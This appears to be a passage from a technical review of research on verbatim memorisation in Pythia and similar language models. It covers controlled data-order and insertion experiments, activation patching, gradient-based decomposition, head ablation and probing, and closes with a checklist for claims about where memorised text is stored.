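Training on new passages can show how place affects memorisation in general, but not why Pythia memorised a particular passage from its own data. To test that, a researcher could replay part of the original run (own suggestion). For the passage at step 60,300 in the opening example, one run would resume at step 60,000 and repeat the original batches up to step 61,000. Another would do the same with a different sequence in place of the passage. With full-size batches, the two runs would differ in one sequence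 out of 1,024,000. Neither would reproduce the released checkpoint exactly, because the optimiser state is only approximate, but both would share that error.

### Complete Pythia runs in other orders

A resumed run covers only a small part of training, so a researcher needs complete runs to compare an exposure near the beginning with one near the end and to include all the forgetting in between. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues describe 45 new runs, nine for each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M). All use the standard Pile and have the usual 154 checkpoints.

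In these 45 runs, the random seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so a difference between runs could come from either. The release lists six more runs of the 160M model, three that change only the data order and three that change only the starting weights. The 160M model is therefore the only size with runs that vary the data order alone. Including the default run, it has four data orders with the same starting weights.

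A stored sequence from one order does not exist in the others. The training software shuffles documents before joining and cutting them, so each order produces different sequences. A comparison has to follow the words instead (own proposal):

1. Choose 64-token passages that lie within one document and have a single copy in the corpus.
2. Use the published indices to find the exposure step of each passage in each order.
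3. Score the passages at every checkpoint of all four runs, always with the same 32-token prompt.
4. Compare the change in log-likelihood after exposure, and the score at the end of training, for the same passage at different steps.

A simple first analysis is a sign test on the passages that the final model recites when trained in one order but not in another. The test counts how often the passage came later in the reciting model's order than in the other model's. If place has no effect, this should happen about half the time. Out of 1,000 such passages, a count of 560 would be clear evidence that later exposure favours recitation, because chance would typically move the count by only about 16 from 500 (own calculation).

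The standard models train on only about 90% of the corpus, so each order should leave out a different tenth (own inference, which can be checked against the indices). About a third of single-copy passages would then be missing from at least one of the four orders (own calculation), and each of these passages would have a complete model that never trained on it. *TRAP* explains that comparing such a model with one that did train on the passage cancels everything the models learn about the text from the rest of their data.

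The three runs with different starting weights show how much of the result is due to chance. If the recited passages vary as much across these runs as across the runs with different orders, there is little reason to attribute the variation to the order. The variation could be large, since van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

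*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports a similar pattern for recitation. The researchers removed memorised sequences from the training data, repeated the pretraining several times, and counted how many of the removed sequences each new model could still complete. The number was fairly stable from run to run, but the sequences completed in different runs did not overlap very much.

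### What researchers have done with the new orders

Van der Wal and colleagues name memorisation as one use for their data orders, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to have scored memorised texts across them. The closest use of the single-factor runs is in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which measures how much different kinds of text contribute to training. Its results were highly consistent when only the starting weights changed, and changing the order may have added somewhat more variation. These results are for whole domains of text, so they are weak evidence about single passages.

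*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* comes closer to comparing one text across orders. It scores the same texts with two 6.9B models, and each model's likelihoods follow only the order in which that model trained. Subtracting another model's log-likelihood to reduce noise worked best when that other model had trained on nearly the same data in a different order. But the two models trained on different versions of the Pile, so they differed in more than order.

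*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* notes that the data indices for seed 2 of the new Pythia runs were missing from the release, which may also rule out one of the three runs that change only the order. At 410M, seeds 3 and 4 had sudden spikes in training loss and performed unusually badly, so a study of memorisation should leave them out.

Model size is a greater limitation. Pythia-160M memorised about 0.5% of its training sequences, or roughly 720,000 (own calculation from the figures for model sizes above). Most of these probably have many copies, so a test on rare passages may have to rely on log-likelihood. The 160M model also loses accuracy late in training, which could be mistaken for forgetting.

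OLMo 2 offers larger models for a narrower comparison. The 1B and 7B models each have three checkpoints from the final phase of pretraining, trained on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* uses them to test whether a text came from one shuffle rather than the others. With 640 tokens of generated text, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1B model and 0.001 for the 7B model, so the order left a detectable trace. A researcher who can rebuild the three orders could compare the same passages at different places within that phase (own suggestion). That phase covers only about 1% of pretraining, so it can't represent an early exposure.

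### Hubble: planned numbers of copies and planned timing

In all the Pythia orders, a text appears at a random point, and the number of copies is whatever the Pile contains. *Hubble* controls both. Its eight main models combine two sizes (1B and 8B parameters), two amounts of data (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions. The standard version trained on English web text. The perturbed version trained in the same way, but with inserted texts such as book passages, biographies and test questions. Each text was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. Before training, *Hubble* removed documents that matched the longer texts, and dropped short test questions that already occurred in the corpus.

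The standard model is a better within-sequence control than anything in Pythia. It has the same size, amount of training and nearly all the same data as the model trained on the inserted text, but it has never seen that text. Subtracting its log-likelihood from the other model's removes the effects of the text's difficulty and of almost all general learning.

Learning from the other inserted texts is still a confound. Biographies with no copies also became more likely in the perturbed models, which had trained on many others with the same template. Random assignment solves this problem because the gain on texts with no copies shows how much the copied texts would have gained anyway. Subtracting that gain gives a difference-in-differences estimate that does not assume parallel trends.

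One copy had very little effect. For passages from little-read books in the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, a test based on loss separated inserted from uninserted texts as follows, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Copies | Separation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages changed measurably from 4 copies, but verbatim recitation began to increase only at 16. With the number of copies fixed, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion, so a duplication count has to be interpreted together with the size of the corpus.

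To test the effect of timing, the researchers trained six further 1B models, confining the insertions in each to one half or one quarter of training. The final model had not memorised texts inserted only in the first quarter. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than in the ordinary perturbed model, where insertions were spread throughout training. The learning rate in the last quarter was less than about a quarter of its peak (own calculation), so the shorter time for forgetting must have outweighed the smaller updates.

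Comparing the first and last quarters is cleaner than comparing either with the ordinary model. Fitting the same number of copies into a quarter of training places them four times closer together than in the ordinary model, which may itself strengthen memorisation (own inference). Even the comparison between quarters measures only the total effect of place in the order, without separating the effects of the learning rate, the model's state and the time left for forgetting.

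These runs support Lesci and colleagues, who recommend placing sensitive data early in training, over the conflicting advice described above. They are stronger evidence than the OLMo tracking study, which compared different texts, but they cover only one model size. Early placement would not protect the data if a developer released the intermediate checkpoints, as EleutherAI did with Pythia.

This control makes the experiment less realistic. Every inserted text is complete, with markers before and after it, while documents in the Pythia data are often cut in two and have no markers. Real texts with many copies also tend to have near-copies, which the clean-up before training removed where it could. Because the models have a different architecture and corpus, *Hubble* can't show why Pythia memorised a particular passage.

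### Twin runs that differ in one sequence

The most exact comparison changes a single row of a single batch. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models (124M parameters) from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, with four models for each of eight random seeds. For each seed, they trained one model on the original data. For the other three, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a row containing a 194-token passage.

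Two of the passages were ordinary prose, one about a person mentioned four times in the corpus and one about an invented person. The third was a string of random characters. For each seed, the four models were bitwise identical at step 199 and training was deterministic afterwards, so only the replaced row could cause them to differ later.

Replacing the row also changed the text around the passage, so Speck and Shepard isolated the effect of the passage by comparing the two prose models of each seed, which trained on the same surrounding text. Fifty steps after the exposure, the model that had trained on a passage predicted it better than the other model. The advantage was 0.039 nats for the passage about the invented person and 0.044 nats for the other, presumably per token, and it was positive for all eight seeds. Unlike an estimate from the Pythia checkpoints, this comparison does not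 need the parallel trends assumption.

By the end of training, the differences were 0.0095 and −0.0093 nats, neither distinguishable from zero. Speck and Shepard conclude that the models learned the passages and then lost them. The evidence is good for the passage about the invented person but weak for the other. Working back from the p-values gives rough 95% intervals of −0.01 to 0.03 nats for the first passage and −0.07 to 0.05 nats for the second (own calculation). The first interval excludes the original advantage of 0.039 nats, so the model most likely lost at least part of it. The second includes the original 0.044, so the whole effect may have survived.

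In paired models, changing one row moved the final weights by up to 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. But the loss barrier between paired models, which is how much the loss rises on a straight path between their weights, was at most 3% of the barrier between models with different seeds. Most of the difference in weights therefore had little effect on what the models predict, and a researcher should not take it as a trace of the text.

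The study has only one exposure step, so it does not test the effect of place in the training order. Its method could be used to test this, because models with the same seed can share all their training up to the insertion (own suggestion). Adding an exposure at step 8,000 would mean training each new model for only the last 1,536 steps. The results would still come from small models and small batches. The passage made up 0.074% of the tokens in its batch, about eight times the share it would have in a Pythia batch (own calculation).

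### What the runs cost

The table gives approximate computing time on A100s, a common type of data-centre GPU. The figures for resumed runs are based on Huang and colleagues' timings and exclude the time needed to rebuild the optimiser. The figures for the GPT-2 runs, the replay and the new Pythia orders scale the published *Hubble* timings by parameters and tokens (own calculations). Small models use the hardware less efficiently, so their actual computing time would be longer.

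| Training | A100-hours |
|---|---|
| One resumed 160M run with 40 insertions, one per 50,000 examples | 6 |
| One resumed 2.8B run with 20 insertions, one per 50,000 examples | 16 |
| All 32 GPT-2 runs | 90 |
| Replay of 1,000 original steps of Pythia-12B | 230 |
| One new data order for Pythia-160M | 450 |
| Six *Hubble* timing runs at 1B | 6,800 |
| One *Hubble* run at 8B on 100 billion tokens | 7,600 |
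| One new data order for Pythia-12B | 33,000 |

The *Hubble* project used about 200,000 hours in total. Its models and the existing Pythia runs with different data orders are free to download, so a study of order should begin by scoring passages in the four 160M runs. For a rare passage that only Pythia-12B reproduces, retraining the model in a new order is too expensive for most research groups, but two replays, one with the passage and one without, would take about 460 hours.

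## Using the pairs to locate memorisation inside the model

Recitation tests and log-likelihoods show that two models differ on a text, but not which parts of the network cause the difference. A researcher can test this with a within-sequence pair by copying internal states from the model that recites the text into the model that does not, and checking whether the second model starts to recite.

### Patching between two models

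For each input token, a Pythia model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to these numbers, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network) adds the result of processing each token's information separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

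Activation patching replaces some of these numbers during a run with numbers from another run. Most studies use one model and two prompts. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the variant needed here, which uses two models and one prompt. Let $M_T$ be the treatment model, which trained on the inserted text, $M_C$ the control model, and $l$ a location in the network. The patched run is

$$M_C(p) \ \text{ with its state at } l \text{ replaced by } v, \qquad v = \text{the state of } M_T \text{ at } l \text{ on the same prompt } p$$

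For example, $l$ could be the residual stream after layer 5 at every token of the prompt. If the control model then predicts the memorised token, the inserted states contained the necessary information and the control model's later layers could use it.

*Weight Patching* points out that patching states between models shows where information takes effect, but not which weights supplied it. If the weights of layer 2 supply the information, for example, a patch after layer 5 can still succeed because the state at that point already contains it.

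A failed patch is harder to interpret, because either the inserted states lacked the information or the control model could not use them. Patching is therefore informative only if one model's later layers can use the other's states.

### The test on Pythia-160M

Huang and colleagues ran this experiment on 160M models they had resumed from step 80,000, with new passages inserted every 10,000 examples. They analysed 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised sequences, including some shuffled ones. They excluded the tokens that the control model predicted unaided, about 25%, which left about 1,500 (own calculation).

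Patching the residual stream after the last layer made the control model produce the next memorised token 85% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that the states are interchangeable for most inputs. But only a final normalisation and the output layer come after that point. The 85% therefore mainly shows that both models convert final states into tokens in the same way, and is weak evidence that layer 5 of one model can use a state from layer 4 of the other (own inference).

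The success rate fell to almost zero when the control model had to produce four memorised tokens in a row. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorised information is distributed across tokens. Another explanation is that they patched only the states of the prompt. Once the control model has written one correct token, it processes that token with its own weights, which were never trained on the passage. The patch would fail after a few tokens even if a single layer of the treatment model held the entire passage (own inference).

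*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports a similar limit in models before and after fine-tuning. For habits such as giving terse answers, the fine-tuned model's processing of the prompt was enough to produce the behaviour in the original model, but the capabilities studied mostly required the fine-tuned weights during generation as well. Recitation may be more like a capability than a habit. Patching the states of both the prompt and each generated token would test this (own suggestion).

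### How much the control model's own components can do

Huang and colleagues also asked whether a component had to change for the model to memorise the text. For the MLP in layer $i$, they compared three patches. The first inserts the states around the MLP but leaves the MLP to work on the control model's own input. The second also gives it the treatment model's input, which it processes with the control model's weights. The third inserts the treatment model's MLP output directly. If $p$ is the share of cases in which the first $n$ memorised tokens appear, the ratio is

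$$R_{i,n} = \frac{p_{\text{input},n} - p_{\text{none},n}}{p_{\text{output},n} - p_{\text{none},n}}$$

The denominator is the MLP's whole contribution, and the numerator is the part that the control model's MLP can reproduce when given the right input. For example, if the three patches produced the memorised token in 10%, 28% and 40% of cases (invented numbers), the ratio would be (28 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 60%. The same method works for attention, but the ratio means little for a component whose whole contribution is close to zero.

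For single tokens, the ratio was above 50% in most attention and MLP layers, meaning that more than half of the effect survived with components that had never trained on the passage. The ratio was lower, about 30%, in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4 (counting from zero). Huang and colleagues think these components probably store memorised information, but add that even 30% makes it hard to isolate what a model has memorised about a single token.

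A training experiment also suggests that attention matters less than the MLPs for storage. Starting from the same 160M checkpoint, they trained only the MLP weights in some models and only the attention weights in others. When a passage appeared once every 50,000 examples, neither kind of model memorised it. When it appeared once every 10,000, the models with only MLP weights trained memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% of what a fully trainable model did. They conclude that changes to the MLPs are necessary, while attention learned from ordinary text is largely sufficient. The comparison slightly favours the MLPs because they hold 35% of the model's weights, while the attention heads hold 17%.

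A separate test within the treatment model replaced the state of one prompt token at one layer with a state from random text. Some memorised tokens stayed the same whichever state was replaced. These tokens seemed to follow from grammar or from nearby words, such as a closing bracket after an opening one. The others depended mostly on states in the middle layers, and the pattern was similar in Pythia-6.9B. However, the method can miss dependence on the prompt. If either of two prompt tokens is enough to identify the passage, replacing one at a time will have no effect (own inference).

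### Checkpoints and sizes that do not match as well

The control and treatment models started from the same checkpoint and trained on almost the same data. Two released checkpoints several thousand steps apart are not guaranteed to be as similar, so a study has to test interchangeability again for each pair and each layer.

One risk of moving states between checkpoints is that the mixture produces an effect that neither checkpoint shows alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved states between checkpoints from before and after instruction training. In one case, the patched model scored −0.48, while the model that supplied the states scored −0.04 by itself.

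For Pythia, untrained texts can reveal this kind of disruption (own suggestion). Suppose that they have an average loss of 2.50 nats per token at step 52,000 and 2.45 at step 56,000. If inserting the later states into the earlier model gives a loss of 2.48, the states are compatible at that layer. If it gives 2.90, the transfer itself damages the model, and a failure to recite would be uninformative. (The values are invented.)

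Inserting states from the earlier checkpoint into the later one may stop recitation simply because the states are incompatible with the later model. Inserting later states into the earlier checkpoint is a stronger test, because such a mismatch is very unlikely to produce the right tokens (own inference).

When the two models in a pair differ in size, their layers don't correspond. The residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token in Pythia-6.9B and 5,120 in the 12B model, which also has more layers. Even when the layer and head counts match, as in the 2.8B and 6.9B models with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, there is no reason to expect the fifth head of a given layer to do the same thing in both.

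A fitted linear map with an offset can partly translate internal states between model sizes. *Patchscopes* (2024) used such maps to insert states from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family. For Pythia, the precision of the predicted token reached about 0.8, and inserting into early layers of the larger model usually worked best. Locating memorisation in a size pair would usually require the opposite direction, from the larger model that reproduces the text to the smaller one that does not. A map from 5,120 numbers to 4,096 has to discard some information, and if it was fitted to ordinary text, it may discard what identifies the passage (own inference). Size pairs are therefore better for comparing behaviour than for locating memorisation inside the model.

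### Splitting a change in loss into three factors

Another approach follows the training updates that lowered a text's loss and asks which weights they changed. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* splits the change in the loss $\ell$ of text $x$ at one training step into contributions:

$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x) - \ell(\theta_s;x) = \sum_{\rho} I_s^{\rho}(x)$$

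$$I_s^{\rho}(x) = -\,\lVert \Phi_s(x) \rVert \; \lVert u_s^{\rho} \rVert \; \cos\!\left(\Phi_s(x),\, u_s^{\rho}\right)$$

Here $\theta_s$ is the model's weights at step $s$. The index $\rho$ runs over every sequence in the batch, plus one term for momentum from earlier batches and one for weight decay. The vector $u_s^{\rho}$ is what source $\rho$ subtracts from the weights, and $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on the text $x$, averaged over the path between the old and new weights.

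The first factor is sensitivity, or how strongly the text's loss reacts to changes in the weights. The second is the size of the update. The third is alignment, which is 1 if the update points in the direction that lowers the text's loss fastest, 0 if it is irrelevant to the text and negative if it raises the loss. With a sensitivity of 2, an update size of 0.01 and an alignment of 0.3, the loss falls by 0.006. With an alignment of 0.18 it falls by 0.0036. (The values are invented.)

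Self-alignment is the alignment between a text and the update it causes. The table gives its values for Pythia-1B through most of later training.

| Group | Self-alignment | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from about step 256 |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Controls | About 0.18 | Near zero |

The paper proposes that recited texts need many copies because updates from other data keep overwriting them, and that recollected texts need only a few because they depend on directions in the weights that other training hardly changes.

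The split can also be calculated layer by layer, because the layers' contributions add up to the total. Memorised texts were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, and their self-alignment was highest there. Of the component types, the MLPs contributed most, about twice as much as for the controls. The overwriting of recited texts was also concentrated in layers 0 to 3. This agrees with Huang and colleagues, who found their lowest ratios in layers 1, 3 and 4 of a smaller model.

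### What self-alignment measures

If the Adam optimiser rescaled all weights equally, a text's update would point along its own gradient, and self-alignment would be close to 1 for every text. The observed values are lower because Adam rescales each weight differently. Self-alignment therefore measures how efficiently one more exposure would lower the text's loss, not whether the weights retain anything from earlier exposures (own inference).

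The memorised texts also had higher self-alignment from the start of training, so part of the difference must come from the texts themselves, as with the early gap in loss. A within-sequence control would measure each text's self-alignment just before and just after its first exposure, and compare the change with that of unexposed texts (own suggestion).

The decomposition is exact for a real training step, but the study simulated its updates instead of using Pythia's real ones. It simulated one update at each of a set of checkpoints, using a batch from the end of the corpus with the sampled texts inserted. The results therefore describe the effect an exposure would have had at those checkpoints rather than the effect of the recorded exposures.

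It also left out the momentum term, because EleutherAI did not release the optimiser's state. With Pythia's settings, momentum gives the accumulated past gradients nine times the weight of the current batch (own calculation), so the missing term is a large part of each real update. The researchers estimated Adam's rescaling from 256 other sequences. They checked the simulated updates and report that these consistently lowered the loss on both memorised and control texts.

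The sample is small as well, with 128 sequences per model, and the study covers sizes from 160M to 6.9B but not 12B.

### Zeroing a small set of weights

*Don't Forget!* then tested whether the weights it had identified mattered. For each checkpoint, the researchers added up the simulated influences on the 64 memorised sequences up to that checkpoint, ranked the weights by how much they had lowered the loss, and set the top ones to zero in the final model. They excluded the embeddings because removing them damaged both recitation and general prediction.

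Zeroing 0.02% of the weights in Pythia-1B, selected using influences up to step 2,000, brought the number of recited sequences close to zero. With influences from later checkpoints, 0.002% was enough. These shares are about 161,000 and 16,000 of the model's roughly 805 million weights outside the embeddings (own calculation). In the smaller interventions, the loss on control texts changed by less than 0.1. The paper gives the shares as 0.0002 and 0.00002, which are fractions according to the appendix, although the term "top-K%" in the main text makes them look like percentages.

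This result is striking, but it has three weaknesses as evidence of storage (my own inferences). First, the researchers chose the weights using the same 64 sequences on which they measured the effect, so the test doesn't show whether the weights matter for other memorised texts.

Second, an exact match is easy to break. If top-token accuracy were 90%, only about two of the 64 sequences would still count as recited, based on the 3% pass rate calculated earlier (own calculation). The count can therefore be near zero even when the model retains most of the text. Top-token accuracy and log-likelihood would show how much remains.

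The third weakness is that step 2,000 is early in training. By then, the model had trained on only about 2% of single-copy texts and 10% of those with five copies (own calculation). Weights identified at that point cannot already have stored most of the recollected sequences. They may be weights where later exposures would store the sequences, or weights that the model needs to process this sort of text in general.

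### One attention head

In the smaller models, removing a single attention head was enough to prevent most of the memorised output. The researchers zeroed the heads in three attention layers, one head at a time. Without head 0 in layer 0, Pythia-1B reproduced only 5 of the 32 recited sequences and 1 of the 32 recollected ones. The loss on control texts also rose by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity (own calculation), so removing the head made the model considerably worse at predicting text in general.

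The result held for models with up to 1B parameters, but the same search found no such head in models with 1.4B or more. The number of heads does not explain the change, because the 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers with 16 heads each (own inference). The paper suggests that larger models use a more refined mechanism with several copies.

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) found a similar low-layer head in a small GPT-Neo model. It also describes memorisation as spread across several layers and components, and found that memorised paragraphs produce larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs do. Fine-tuning only the high-gradient weights removed the memorised text.

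### Distributed or removable

These results seem to conflict with evidence that memorisation is distributed. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed attention heads that a model did not need for a given benchmark. For each Pythia model, they started with 20,000 memorised sequences and counted how many it still recited after the removal. The figures below are for the 2.8B model, which has 1,024 heads. Each random row is an average over five random selections of the same number of heads.

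| Heads removed | Still recited | Effect on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 396 not needed for WikiText | 2,875 | Perplexity improved from 7.56 to 7.32 |
| 396 at random | 4,326 | Perplexity rose to 18.30 |
| 249 not needed for LAMBADA | 6,995 | Accuracy rose from 0.749 to 0.754 |
| 249 at random | 7,326 | Accuracy fell to 0.362 |

The two benchmarks selected different sets of heads, and removing either set suppressed recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is distributed across the attention mechanism. The random removals suggest a simpler explanation, that recitation may be so fragile that almost any large removal stops it. The selected removals preserved the benchmark scores, but WikiText is encyclopaedia prose, while most of what Pythia memorises is code and other structural text. A head that WikiText doesn't need may be necessary for any source code, memorised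 or not (own inference). Measuring the loss on unmemorised code would test this.

They also report that the gap between the two highest-ranked tokens fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised text and only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other text. This is weaker evidence of a selective effect than it seems, because the gap on other text had much less room to fall (own inference).

Studies also disagree about how deep in the model memorisation occurs. Dentan and colleagues contrast the findings on early layers with work in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation but preserved performance. These interventions may identify parts that recitation needs rather than the place where the text is stored, which would help explain the disagreement. A model may need many parts to recite one passage, and removing any of them would prevent the recitation.

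*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes such a mechanism, in which attention heads identify the input sequence and pass this information to the MLPs, which store the memories. If so, removing such a head would stop recall even though the MLPs still stored every memorised sequence.

The frozen-attention experiment supports this explanation for Pythia-160M. At that size, zeroing one head stops most recitation, yet a model can memorise a passage with all its heads frozen. A head may therefore be necessary for reciting a text even if storing that text did not change the head (own inference). The two experiments used different texts, so running both on the same texts would strengthen the argument.

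A model can also retain text that appears to have been removed. Huang and colleagues applied three removal methods to GPT-Neo 125M, including one that fine-tunes the 0.1% of weights with the highest gradients. They then tried about a thousand variations of each prompt, moving its boundaries or replacing words with similar ones, and recorded the longest correct continuation.

| Method | Original prompt | Best varied prompt |
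|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (training to raise the text's loss) | 19 tokens | 35 tokens |
| Fine-tuning 0.1% of weights | 23 tokens | 36 tokens |
| Removing 0.1% of neurons | 4 tokens | 14 tokens |

For the first two methods, the share of sequences for which the model could still produce all 50 tokens rose from 22% to 56%. Some of the increase comes from taking the best of many attempts, and some varied prompts included up to 20 tokens of the answer, but much of the text was still in the model.

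The parts researchers find are often not specific to one text either. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested localisation methods by inserting information into known weights and by deleting memorised text. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), it was hard with every method to delete the target text without also damaging other memorised sequences.

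Finding where information takes effect may not identify the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared layers where restoring a state by patching recovered a fact with layers where editing the weights changed it. The patching results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of edited layer already explained. The study concerns short facts rather than long passages, but locating where memorised text takes effect could likewise fail to show where it is stored.

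On this evidence, memorisation in Pythia is spread unevenly over the network and involves more than a few weights. Lower layers matter most in several studies, and the MLPs seem more important than attention for storing new text. The removal experiments show that recitation depends on some small sets of parts, at least in smaller models, but have not shown that those parts contain the text.

### A probing claim that the same texts could test

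A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal states. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* uses probes to look for a sign of memorisation shared by different texts. The researchers took texts that Pythia-70M had memorised, such as software licences, and wrote a paraphrase of each that the model had not memorised. They trained the probe on all but one of these pairs and tested it on the remaining pair.

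A probe might succeed merely because any two versions of a text are easy to tell apart. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure with two unmemorised paraphrases of each text and subtracted that accuracy:

$$g_d = \text{accuracy}_d(\text{memorised or paraphrase}) - \text{accuracy}_d(\text{paraphrase 1 or 2})$$

Here $d$ is the depth in the network. With seven texts, the average gap was 0.323 in Pythia-70M and between 0.274 and 0.334 in the models from 160M to 1B. The paper concludes that the models have an internal feature of memorisation that generalises to texts the probe was not trained on.

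Removing the direction that the probe reads hardly affected recitation. At the depth where the gap was largest, the removal reduced the gap from 0.643 to 0.161 but lowered the log-likelihood of the memorised texts by at most 0.116 nats per token. In a small test model with 32 heads, editing one head stopped the model from reciting its text but left the probe perfectly accurate. The paper infers that the model still encodes text it no longer recites.

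But the probe may be detecting another property the memorised texts share, such as being common or predictable. A Pythia-70M network with random weights, which had memorised nothing, still had an average gap of 0.188, or 58% of the trained model's (own calculation). Its gap was largest in the first layer and disappeared by the last, whereas the trained model's was largest at depth four, so training added something. This comparison doesn't show whether it added memorisation or general learning about such texts.

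A larger test with 30 documents from the Pile has the same problem. It compared the documents that the model reproduced best, with 98% of tokens correct, with those it reproduced worst, at 35%. The gap reached 0.413. Of the 30 memorised documents, 28 came from GitHub, so the probe could be separating predictable code from less predictable code (own inference).

The random network is already an extreme within-sequence control, because it processes the same texts before any training. A more useful control would be a checkpoint shortly before the model memorised them (own suggestion). The researcher would train a new probe at each checkpoint, since the states may not be interchangeable, and compare the gaps. If the gap is 0.30 before memorisation and 0.32 afterwards, the probe is mostly reading a property of the texts. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.32, and texts without an exposure show no such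 rise, the claim is much stronger. (The values are invented.)

Software licences are unsuitable for this test because they appear too early and too often in training. Texts with few copies would work better, and so would the passages in the resumed runs.

In the paper, the probe was perfectly accurate on another small test model, trained on nine secrets, but its best accuracy was 0.661 on a model that had never memorised them. This within-sequence comparison suggests that training on the texts changed what the probe could read, though this has not yet been shown for natural text in Pythia.

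Even then, the model may not use a property that can be read from its states. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read the carried digit in an addition problem from a model's states. But in 64 controlled pairs of problems, swapping those states never produced the full answer that a changed carry should have given.

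### Checks for a localisation claim

The following order starts with the cheapest checks (own proposal). A claim that fails one of them seldom needs the next.

1. **Remove random parts of equal size.** They should come from the same layers and the same type of component, with weights of similar magnitude. If removing them stops recitation about as often, the chosen parts are not special.

2. **Measure the loss on other texts.** These should include unmemorised texts of the same kind, and texts that are just as predictable but not memorised, such as numbered lists. Memorised texts that played no part in choosing the weights will show whether the parts serve one passage or recitation in general.

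3. **Repeat the removal at the earlier checkpoint.** Let $Y^-$ be a text's log-likelihood after the removal. The part of the effect that appeared between checkpoints $a$ and $b$ is

$$\left[Y_b(x) - Y_b^-(x)\right] - \left[Y_a(x) - Y_a^-(x)\right]$$

In an invented example, removing a head lowers the text's log-likelihood from −2 to −40 at the later checkpoint and from −60 to −85 at the earlier one. Removing the head already lowered it by 25 nats before the model memorised the text, so only 13 of the later 38 nats are new. The same calculation should be done on texts the model has not trained on, because the head may also have become more important for text in general.

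4. **Vary the prompt after the removal.** If the model recites the passage from a slightly different starting point, the removal blocked one route to the text and left the text in place.

5. **Copy the parts into the control model.** This is the most direct test of storage, and it needs a control and a treatment model with interchangeable states. If the control model begins to recite the passage after receiving only the chosen weights, those weights carry what it was missing. If it does not, they may still be necessary for recitation, but something outside them is necessary too.
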